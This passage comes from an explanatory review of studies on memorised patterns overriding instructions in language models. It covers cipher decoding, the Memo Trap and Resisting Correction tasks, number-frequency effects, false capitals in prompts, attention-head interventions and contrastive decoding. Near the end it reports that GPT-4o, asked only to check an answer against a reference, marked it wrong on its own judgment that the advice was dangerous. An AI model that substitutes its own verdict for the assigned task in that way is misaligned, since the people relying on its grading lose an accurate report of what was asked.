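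They also found signs of a general but error-prone procedure. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected if the model could move in either direction and risked a mistake at each step. Going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. Rot-13 should then be the hardest shift, yet accuracy jumped there. GPT-4 therefore seems to have used both a learned procedure and memorised material, and the prior affected the outcome of both.

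None of this helped unless the model wrote out the letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about what it was with a plain request.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of their earlier tasks. The gap between common and rare versions almost disappeared. When joining letters, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

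Scores that close to perfect can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", and it was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. They also made the cipher task harder by using less likely sentences. o1 did about equally well on rot-13 and rot-12 with ordinary sentences, but it did better on rot-13 with unlikely ones.

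o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

Although OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, it reported how many tokens the model used. The model used far more on the rare cipher and on second letters than on the common versions, though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the counts were almost identical. The additional tokens are a form of interference, like the extra seconds in Stroop's experiment. We can't tell from them whether the model was resisting a practised response or working through a less familiar procedure.

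McCoy and colleagues suggest that the prior could affect each word as the model writes its reasoning, or that it could affect the choice between several lines of reasoning by making the one with the more familiar answer seem more plausible. They could not test either possibility because the reasoning was hidden.

Better instructions have helped some later models with rare ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating task instructions, and on shift ciphers its prompts improved accuracy most for the less common shifts. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting. The suggested reason is that the prompts spell out what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, they helped by supplying a missing procedure rather than by suppressing a practised answer. On rot-10, however, the prompts helped Llama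 3.1 405B but hurt GPT-4o.

Running a program removes the problem more completely, because code shifts letters the same way whatever they spell. McCoy and colleagues noticed in informal trials that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks when it did so.

Without code, a reasoning model can still use a practised skill to carry out a rare task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints worked answers to an addition problem in base 7, 66 + 50. In one, the model writes that this is "not our usual base-10 system". It converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts the sum to the correct base-7 answer, 146. The familiar arithmetic is an intermediate step here. It would override the instruction only if the model stopped at 83 or added the original digits as if they were in base ten, which would give 116.

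## Familiar sayings with a different ending requested

A model can fail to decode a rare cipher because it lacks the skill, even if no practised response interferes. Ending a sentence with a given word takes almost no skill, but models can still get it wrong when the sentence is a familiar saying. One test item asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Many language models give "fonder" a higher probability than "heavy".

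The item comes from Memo Trap, a set of 936 such requests by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu. It was one of 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest, which drew 99 submissions, in *Inverse Scaling*. They ran the winning tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others, the largest of which used about 100,000 times as much training computation as the smallest. They also gave people a sample of the Memo Trap items, and every answer matched the intended one.

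### Scoring two endings

The researchers measure the probability the model gives to each of two endings, without requiring it to write anything, and rescale the two values to add up to one. For example, if a model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.30 and "heavy" 0.10, the rescaled values are 0.75 and 0.25. The log-probability margin is −1.1, and the item counts as wrong.

Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores well below that must favour the familiar ending. But Memo Trap has no neutral controls, such as a request to end an unfamiliar sentence with "heavy", so the score doesn't show whether the model understood the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues mention another weakness, which is that a model might favour the familiar word only as the start of a longer ending. They suggest adding a full stop to each option, although the item they print already has one.

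In most families of models, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models grew. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both still went from above chance to below it. GPT-4 and an early version of it with further training on human preferences also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

### Repeating a sentence with its mistake

In Resisting Correction, another winner, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake. The prompt gives the instruction and two examples of correctly copied sentences. It then gives a sentence with a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and the beginning of a copy. The two options for the next word are the misspelling and the correct spelling. Other items change a word in a famous quotation or make a singular noun plural.

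Small models usually repeated the mistake as asked, and larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy partly recovered in the largest versions of PaLM, OPT, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model was more accurate than its smallest.

The small models' high scores are weak evidence that they understood the instruction. Both examples show plain copying, and a model that just kept copying would get every item right.

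The decline was steeper in two families tuned to be more helpful, which surprised McKenzie and colleagues because this tuning is supposed to make models better at following instructions. One possible reason is that people who give a chat model a faulty sentence usually want it fixed. If the tuning examples reflect that, they make correction itself a practised response.

### Why a larger model might do worse

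Larger models memorise more of their training text. McKenzie and colleagues cite one experiment in which models ten times larger memorised about 19% more of the training data, and another in which models memorised repeated text at a much higher rate than text that appeared once. Well-known sayings are repeated text of this kind. Larger models should also follow instructions better, so their accuracy on this task depends on whether memorisation or instruction-following increases faster with size.

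Suppose the saying adds some amount to the log-probability of "fonder", and the instruction adds some amount to that of "heavy". The margin is the second amount minus the first. With invented figures:

| Model | Pull of the saying | Pull of the instruction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Large | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |

The instruction affects the medium model four times as strongly as the small one, but the medium model still gives the wrong answer because it has memorised the saying much better. In the Bayesian terms used for ciphers, its prior has sharpened faster than its likelihood. The large model gets the item right again because the medium model had already memorised the saying almost fully, while the effect of the instruction kept growing with model size.

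### Does the decline reverse?

There is some evidence for this kind of recovery. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest had about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the tasks, including one about redefined words, still showed a decline up to that size. One improved with size, and six got worse and then better, among them Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. These are the percentages of right answers, by number of parameters:

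| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, original prompt | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, with one solved item | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, with one solved item and its reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction, original prompt | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction, with one solved item | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |

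The recovery is incomplete. With the original prompts, the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest on both tasks, and it remained below chance on Memo Trap. GPT-4's low score also counts against a general recovery, though GPT-4 can't be placed on the same curve because OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

Adding one solved item to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy on Memo Trap from 40.2% to 65.9%. The example probably made it clearer that the user wanted an unusual ending, since it cannot have weakened the model's memory of the sayings. Some of the original errors must therefore be due to the instruction's weak effect.

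Adding written reasoning to the example raised accuracy further, to 82.5%, but this figure isn't strictly comparable. For this prompt, the model had to write out its answer, and Wei and colleagues checked for an exact match instead of scoring two options. The smallest model scored 4.5%, well below its score with two options, and they attribute such low scores to its limited ability to write out reasoning.

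The initial drop in PaLM's accuracy may not be due to size alone, because the smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion.

### The same decline during training

In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to separate the effects of size and training. Pythia's developers trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. Michaelov and Bergen tested each model at eight points in its training, starting at 4 billion tokens.

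Accuracy on Memo Trap fell during training, and it fell faster in the larger models. On Resisting Correction, accuracy generally rose with both model size and training. Only the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training.

McKenzie and colleagues followed a family of Anthropic models through training in the same way. On Memo Trap, the smaller models improved throughout, while the larger ones improved at first and then declined. On Resisting Correction, only the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, got worse towards the end. The size at which the decline begins varies between families and tasks, but in both families it tended to affect the larger models.

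Comparing two saved copies of one model comes closer to testing training frequency than comparing models of different sizes does, because the copies have the same architecture and differ only in how much text they were trained on. The later copy was trained on more repetitions of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", but also on more of everything else, including instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the saying. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each saying appears in it and check whether accuracy falls earlier for the common ones.

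### Amplifying the instruction

If the instruction moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, one remedy is to exaggerate its effect. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, do this without retraining the model. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record its *logits*, the scores it gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. Call these $L_O$.
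2. Run it again on a weakened prompt, usually the same text without the instruction. In the Memo Trap example this would be "Absence makes the heart grow". Call these logits $L_W$.
3. Add a multiple of the difference to the original logits:

$$L = L_O + \alpha\,(L_O - L_W).$$

4. Turn the result into probabilities, choose the next word, and repeat for the word after it.

The number $\alpha$ sets how much to exaggerate, and a value of zero leaves the model unchanged. In terms of probabilities, each word's new weight is proportional to

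$$\frac{p_O^{\,1+\alpha}}{p_W^{\,\alpha}},$$

where $p_O$ is its probability with the instruction and $p_W$ its probability without. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three possible next words:

| Next word | With instruction | Without instruction | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fonder | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| heavy | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 20 |
| quote | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 100 |

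With the ordinary prompt, "fonder" is three times as probable as "heavy". At $\alpha = 1$, "heavy" is five times as probable as "fonder", and the margin rises from −1.1 to +1.6. But at $\alpha = 2$, the most probable word is "quote", which makes no sense here. The instruction contains that word, which made it 100 times as likely as before, and the method amplifies this side effect too. Comparing only "heavy" and "fonder" would not reveal this error.

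Douglas and colleagues justify the formula by treating the model's output as a mixture of the correct continuation, $p_C$, and a continuation driven by the familiar text, $p_L$:

$$p_O \propto p_C^{\,\gamma}\, p_L^{\,1-\gamma}.$$

If the weakened prompt gives exactly $p_L$, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$ recovers $p_C$. With equal shares, $\alpha$ is 1. But nobody knows the shares in advance, and the weakened prompt only approximates $p_L$, so users have to find a good $\alpha$ by trial and error.

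Douglas and colleagues tested the method on 11 models and four kinds of task, such as reciting the alphabet without the letter D. At $\alpha = 2$, it improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. On the alphabet and similar sequences, Mistral 7B's probability of a correct answer rose from 47.8% to 66.9%. The largest loss was about four percentage points, for a GPT-3.5 model that had to break a repeating pattern. They report an average gain of 30 points, but their individual results average about 15.

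They did not use Memo Trap, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, had already tested the same formula on it under the name *context-aware decoding*. Shi and colleagues designed their method mainly for documents that contradict what a model has memorised, and they run the model with and without the document. For Memo Trap, they treated the instruction as the document. At $\alpha = 1$, these were the percentages of exactly right answers:

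| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| OPT 30B | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 | 88.7 |

LLaMA 13B's score more than doubled. The formula can only amplify an existing effect, so the instruction must already have been raising the probability of the right ending on many of the items the model had got wrong. This suggests that the model registered the instruction but the saying overrode it.

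FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model of the three, did much better than the others even with ordinary decoding, and its larger version did better than its smaller one. So although instruction tuning seemed to worsen this kind of error in Resisting Correction, it doesn't always do so. FLAN-T5 also differs from the other models in architecture and training text, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

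Both methods need two runs of the model for each word, and someone has to decide which part of the prompt to remove. They can also make answers worse when the model was already using the prompt well. With context-aware decoding, the larger FLAN-T5 model's score on ordinary questions with a supporting document fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) reports a much greater loss for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. On questions that the model usually answered correctly with or without the supporting text, exact matches fell from 86% to 73.5% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and to 36% at $\alpha = 1$. A measure that gives credit for partial matches fell less, from 91% to 56% at $\alpha = 1$, so some of the lost answers were probably close to correct.

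A more recent approach edits the model's internal activations instead of its output. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's average activations on questions alone with those on the same questions after a contradictory passage. Shifting the activations one way or the other along this difference makes the model rely more on the prompt or more on its memory. They report that the same difference works across several datasets, and their tests included Memo Trap.

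### Newer models and longer reasoning

The results by model size cover models up to GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) later tested three reasoning models on the contest's tasks to see whether longer reasoning would also reduce accuracy. On Resisting Correction, all three improved as they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, and its accuracy stayed level as the reasoning got further extended.

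A related test suggests that the leading models of 2025 still had trouble with familiar sayings. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 Italian proverbs and asked them to choose the exact ending. All four endings were wrong, so the right choice was a fifth option, "None of the other answers". An equivalent item in English would begin "Actions speak", with "at higher volume compared to speech" as one of the wrong endings.

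OpenAI's o3 chose the fifth option for 86% of the proverbs, GPT-4o for 64% and Llama 4 Maverick for 6%. When the researchers added the true ending to the list, the same models scored 98%, 92% and 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73% with reasoning and 46% without. Most wrong choices, including 87% of o3's, were literal paraphrases of the true ending. The models seem to have chosen the option closest to the practised ending, but this isn't quite an override, because the practised ending itself was not on the list. In their written reasoning, two of the models often mentioned the true ending without noting that it was missing.

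Some models may have assumed that the user had mistyped the proverb. Mensa and colleagues noticed this habit and stated in every prompt that the options contained no typing errors. The models still made these mistakes, so either the statement had too little effect or the assumption explains only some of the mistakes. Running the same items without the statement would show how much it helped.

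## Memorised facts against facts stated in the prompt

Researchers who ran the experiments on sayings assumed, without counting, that the familiar endings appeared many times in the training data. Other researchers have counted how often numbers and capital cities appear, and in one experiment with verbs they changed the frequencies. These studies give the most direct evidence on how frequency affects a practised response, though few include an instruction that the response could override.

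### Common and uncommon numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models calculate better with numbers that are common in their training text. The researchers used GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and two smaller models. All three learned from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs. They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50.

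Their main measure is the *performance gap*, which is the accuracy on the most common tenth of the first numbers minus the accuracy on the rarest tenth. For unit conversions, they counted how often the number appeared close to the unit. These are GPT-J's results with two solved examples:

| Task | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
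| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 points |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% with the rarest. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight solved examples.

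Extra examples did not always close the gap. In one version, the researchers replaced the multiplication sign with "#", so that GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples. When the number of examples increased from two to 16, average accuracy rose from 3.1% to 11.0%, but the gap grew from 14.1 to 39.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement was therefore on the more common numbers.

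Another possible explanation is that common numbers are easier. The ten or so most common numbers below 100 probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. The gap is smaller for addition, which fits this explanation, but that could also be because GPT-J already got most sums right. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for why GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23, which is less common but almost the same size.

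Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed other explanations. They do cite two earlier studies that varied the training text, and both found that frequency affected whether a model memorised a particular fact or verb rule. Their own test also has no items in which a practised answer conflicts with the correct one. A wrong answer to 23 × 18 shows that the model lacks a reliable procedure, as GPT-4 did with rare ciphers, but not that a more practised answer displaced the right one.

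### A false capital in the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested models on prompts that contradict memorised facts. One prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or repeat "London" from the prompt. The researchers paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and ran them on GPT-2 models and on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, so they counted how often each country and city appears there and sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency.

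The models gave a country's real capital more often when the country was more common in the Pile. Larger models gave the real capital more often overall. As model size increased, this preference appeared first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

The frequency of the stated city also mattered: the models were less likely to repeat more common cities. A false statement naming Beijing, for example, would tend to succeed less often than one naming Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequency simply made a word more likely to be produced. One possible reason, which Yu and colleagues did not test, is that training associates Beijing so strongly with China that it is harder to associate with another country, while Palikir has few associations of any kind.

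Some of the effect of country frequency could come from capitals the model never learned. Without a memorised answer, a model will repeat the one in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) added the missing control by also asking the questions without a false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named 85% or more of the capitals correctly, so gaps in knowledge can't explain most of their answers. These gaps matter much more for other facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could name none of the authors in a set of 500 books, so their acceptance of false authors is little evidence of how they handle conflicts between memory and prompt.

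Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, but estimated frequency from a general word list instead of counting mentions in each model's training text. Of these models, 17 clearly gave the real capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that these two models may have seen even rarely mentioned countries often enough to remember them well, since Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. Alternatively, the word list may be a poor guide to Qwen3's training text.

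Another, simpler possibility is that the models gave the memorised answer too rarely to show whether they do so more often for common countries. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the real capital on 0.0% of the prompts in one test, and Qwen3-32B on 2.1%. Memory could still be pulling the models towards the real capital, and a log-probability margin would reveal that pull even when they don't give the memorised answer.

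These low percentages also depended on the wording. When the researchers replaced the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the two models gave the real capital about 95% of the time, perhaps because "Of course" suggests that a correction is coming. Stating the false capital twice instead of once had the opposite effect and made every Pythia model choose it on 85 to 97% of prompts. One extra sentence in the prompt could therefore outweigh a very large number of sentences in training.

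A model can take an answer from the prompt without correctly interpreting the prompt. When the statement was changed to say that London is *not* the capital, the smallest Pythia model tested still answered "London" about as often as before, probably because it was just copying the city. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the negation reduced the rate of "London" answers by 42 points.

Frequency may also be only part of what makes a memory strong. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats frequency and consistency separately. It uses Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, and how rarely people edit the fact's Wikidata entry to estimate how consistent it is. Which matters more varies with the subject. Cohen and colleagues drew a similar distinction for practice in the Stroop task.

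### Attention heads that favour memory or the prompt

An *attention head* is one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel in each layer of a transformer. It adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier text to the model's running calculation. Each head learns its own weighting, so one head may copy a word from the prompt while another retrieves a fact associated with a name.

Each head's output contributes to the scores of possible next words, which lets researchers estimate how much one head favours "Warsaw" over "London". Call this difference $h$, and let $r$ be the difference contributed by the rest of the model. If the researchers multiply the head's output by $\alpha$, then

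$$\text{lead of "Warsaw"} = r + \alpha h.$$

In an invented example, $h$ is 3 and $r$ is −1. With the head working normally ($\alpha = 1$), "Warsaw" leads by 2. Removing the head ($\alpha = 0$) puts "London" ahead by 1, and reversing it with $\alpha = -0.7$ puts "London" ahead by 3.1. The formula is an approximation, because later layers also respond to the change.

Yu and colleagues looked for such heads among the 384 in Pythia-1.4B and found one, in layer 15, that strongly favoured the memorised capital. Multiplying this head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that gave the stated city from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share that gave the real capital from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised the share of real capitals only to 50%, and amplifying a head that favoured the prompt raised the share of stated cities by only about 12 points.

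After the reversal, the country's frequency no longer affected the answer. This suggests that the head carries much of the frequency effect, but only 4% of answers came from memory, so any remaining effect would have been hard to detect.

The reversal also changed the form of the answers. Before it, many answers named neither city, and most of those just repeated the country's name. The number of answers that began with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 ended with the stated city. The model may therefore have begun copying the prompt's whole sentence instead of selecting between two facts. The head also seems specialised, because it promotes mostly geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, a set of facts on many subjects, answers giving the memorised fact and answers giving the stated fact both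 became rarer, and invalid answers became more common.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found heads that favour memory in a different way. They took 10,000 facts from CounterFact that the model could complete correctly and wrote prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 model continued with the true answer 4% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B did so 30%.

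In GPT-2, two late attention heads accounted for about 70% of the heads' total support for the true answer over the false one. They drew mainly on the false word in the prompt and lowered its score, with little or no boost to the true answer. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the weight they gave to the false word by five strengthened the suppression and raised the share of true answers to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia had the same result.

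The models also gave the true answer more often when it was closer in meaning to the false one. This effect was strongest in the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, which gave the true answer almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero. To choose which heads to remove, they measured each head's influence by replacing its output with the output from a prompt that lacked the stated answer, leaving the other heads unchanged. They then removed the heads that most favoured the unwanted source. Across eight models, removing heads that favoured the prompt raised the share of answers giving the memorised capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that favoured memory raised the share giving the stated capital from 50.3% to 88.8%.

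Jin and colleagues also tried simply telling the models which source to use. Asking for an answer from memory backfired in GPT-2 XL, where memorised capitals fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. But GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, so it may have treated the request as ordinary text to continue. (Context-aware decoding strengthens only the prompt's influence and so can't help when memory should win.)

All three studies locate the competition mainly in the later layers and find that changing a few attention heads can alter the answer. Their results differ on how general those heads are. The heads that Jin and colleagues selected using capitals also worked on other kinds of fact, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised the share of memorised answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. The single head found by Yu and colleagues did not transfer to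 other subjects.

The studies also differ on how hard it is to make a model answer from memory. Yu and colleagues increased such answers only slightly, while the other two teams increased them a lot. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their broader set of facts, their prompts or their more precise intervention could explain the difference. Their discovery of heads that suppress the false word offers another explanation. If the model answers from memory mainly because of these heads, amplifying a head that promotes the true word may have little effect.

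The labels "memory head" and "context head" may not be permanent. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li and others in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changed slightly. Even when an edit controls the answer, the unedited model may choose differently. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises this problem for related work that edits internal representations. More recent work, such as Wang's *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), applies activation patching to words that the prompt redefines.

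### Which source the task calls for

The prompts about capitals don't specify whether the model should answer from memory or from the prompt. "Warsaw" is the right answer for someone who wants to know the real capital of Poland, but "London" is right for someone writing a story in which London is the capital of Poland. Answering from memory is an override only if the instruction was to use the prompt, so a test of overrides has to state which source to use. The word "Redefine" in the prompts of Ortu and colleagues comes closer to doing this, but it is a weak instruction for a model without instruction tuning.

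*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives an example of a conflict where the correct answer depends on the request. A document names David Nutter as the director of a film, but the model learned in training that it was Gus Trikonis. The answer should be Nutter if the request begins "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it begins "Based on your own knowledge".

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested both kinds of request on five open models and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5.2. They first identified questions to which a model consistently gave the same answer. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For instance, if a model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance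 party.

Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But memorised facts interfered when the models had to answer a question, even though they were told to use only the passage. Every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 points between agreeing and absurd passages.

The reverse also happened when GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with absurd ones, so contradictory passages often displaced the memorised answer that the instruction called for. Chat models probably get a lot of practice at answering from supplied text, so using the passage may be the practised response in this task. However, the comparison with agreeing passages exaggerates the drop,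 because those passages contain the answer. A control with no passage would show how well GPT-5.2 does on its own.

Memorised facts can also interfere when a model marks other models' answers. Sun and colleagues describe a question about treating toothache, for which the supplied passage recommended motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because the advice was dangerous and untrue. Many users would welcome that objection, but GPT-4o had been asked only to check the answer against the reference.

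A study of the models' internal states suggests that an instruction can change the balance without fully settling it. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and added false claims such as that New York is the capital of France. At each layer and each step of the model's written reasoning, they copied the internal state into a separate run of the same model and checked which answer appeared in the resulting text. Their score is the share of states that produced the true answer minus the share that produced the false one. These are the median scores:

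| Added to the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The control sentence, "New York is a city", mentions the false answer without claiming that it is right. It lowered the score much less than the false claim did. The two instructions moved the score in the expected directions, but telling a model to trust its own knowledge restored only part of the lost score, and very little in Llama. The measure may overstate the strength of the false answer, since a model has to mention New York to explain why the claim is wrong.

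### Changing how often a verb pattern appears

Counting can show that frequency and behaviour are correlated, but changing the frequency is a better test of cause. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this with English verbs in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*. People say both "gave the books to the library" and "gave the library the books", but with "donate" only the first pattern sounds right. One theory, *statistical preemption*, is that people learn to avoid "donated the library the books" because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" in situations where either pattern would convey the meaning.

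To measure a model's preference, the researchers used *surprisal*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. They averaged it over each sentence and subtracted the usual pattern's surprisal from the unusual one's:

$$\Delta S = \bar{S}_{\text{unusual}} - \bar{S}_{\text{usual}}.$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the usual pattern. They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on sets of 5,000 sentences that changed how often ten verbs appeared in each pattern. Another ten verbs served as controls. They repeated the training with five random seeds and got these average results, in bits per word:

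| Change in the fine-tuning data | Preference before | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern three times as frequent | 0.94 | +0.73 |
| Both patterns equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Unusual pattern three times as frequent | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| Control verbs | 0.96 | +0.03 |

In the first row, the preference for the usual pattern rose from 0.94 to 1.67 bits. This means the pattern went from about 1.9 to 3.2 times as probable per word, averaged over the sentence. The preference hardly changed for verbs whose frequencies the researchers had not altered, so the effect was specific to the verbs they had targeted.

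If the usual pattern started with less than 75% of a verb's uses, tripling the unusual pattern makes it the more common one. For such verbs, a simple count would predict a larger fall in the preference for the usual pattern than from making the two equal, but the fall was, puzzlingly, smaller. Guo and colleagues instead compare the large rise in preference from tripling the usual pattern with the small fall from tripling the unusual one. They attribute the difference to established patterns inhibiting their alternatives. They also accept that pretraining may have favoured the usual pattern so heavily that more examples of it easily reinforced the preference, while more examples of the unusual pattern had to work against it. This would not explain why making the patterns equal had more effect than reversing them.

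The control condition is also hard to interpret. The researchers describe its data as balanced, which presumably means that each verb kept its original proportions. If it meant equal numbers of both patterns, the preference should have fallen as it did in the second row.

In a separate comparison of existing models, the frequency of the competing pattern mattered more than the frequency of the verb itself. In LLaMA-2 7B, verbs with one dominant alternative pattern had an average preference of 2.36 bits, compared with 0.91 for equally common verbs without such an alternative. This result is consistent with the 1990 Stroop network, in which interference depended on a pathway's strength relative to its competitor's.

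The experiment is evidence that frequency helps cause these preferences, but it fine-tuned a finished model rather than changing what the model learned from the start. Guo and colleagues consider studies that control all of the training text a stronger test of how such preferences arise.

Their evidence about instructions is even less direct. They measured which of two phrasings with the same meaning GPT-2 preferred when nobody had asked for either, so they observed a change in the model's prior, with no instructed response to override. A clear request for the unusual pattern might overcome a preference of 1.67 bits as easily as one of 0.94. Researchers could test this by changing the frequencies in the same way in a model that follows instructions well, then asking it to use the unusual pattern and counting how often it fails.

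## Familiar words given new meanings

Wang tested whether a familiar pattern would override an instruction, which the verb experiment could not show because it gave none. The instructions assigned common words temporary meanings, as contracts and technical manuals often do. One prompt begins, 'A glossary for this document defines "doctor" as "forest"', and asks for a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The instructed response is "forest", and the practised one is "hospital".

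### The margin lost to "hospital"

Wang compared the probabilities that a model gives to the two words, without having it write an answer. For a prompt $x$, the log-probability margin is

$$S(x) = \log P(\text{forest} \mid x) - \log P(\text{hospital} \mid x).$$

The neutral control puts a word with few associations, such as "class", in place of "doctor" in both the definition and the question. "Forest" is still the right answer and "hospital" is still the rival, but nothing in the prompt now suggests a hospital. The interference score is the difference between the two margins:

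$$\Delta = \text{average } S(\text{neutral}) - S(\text{conflict}).$$

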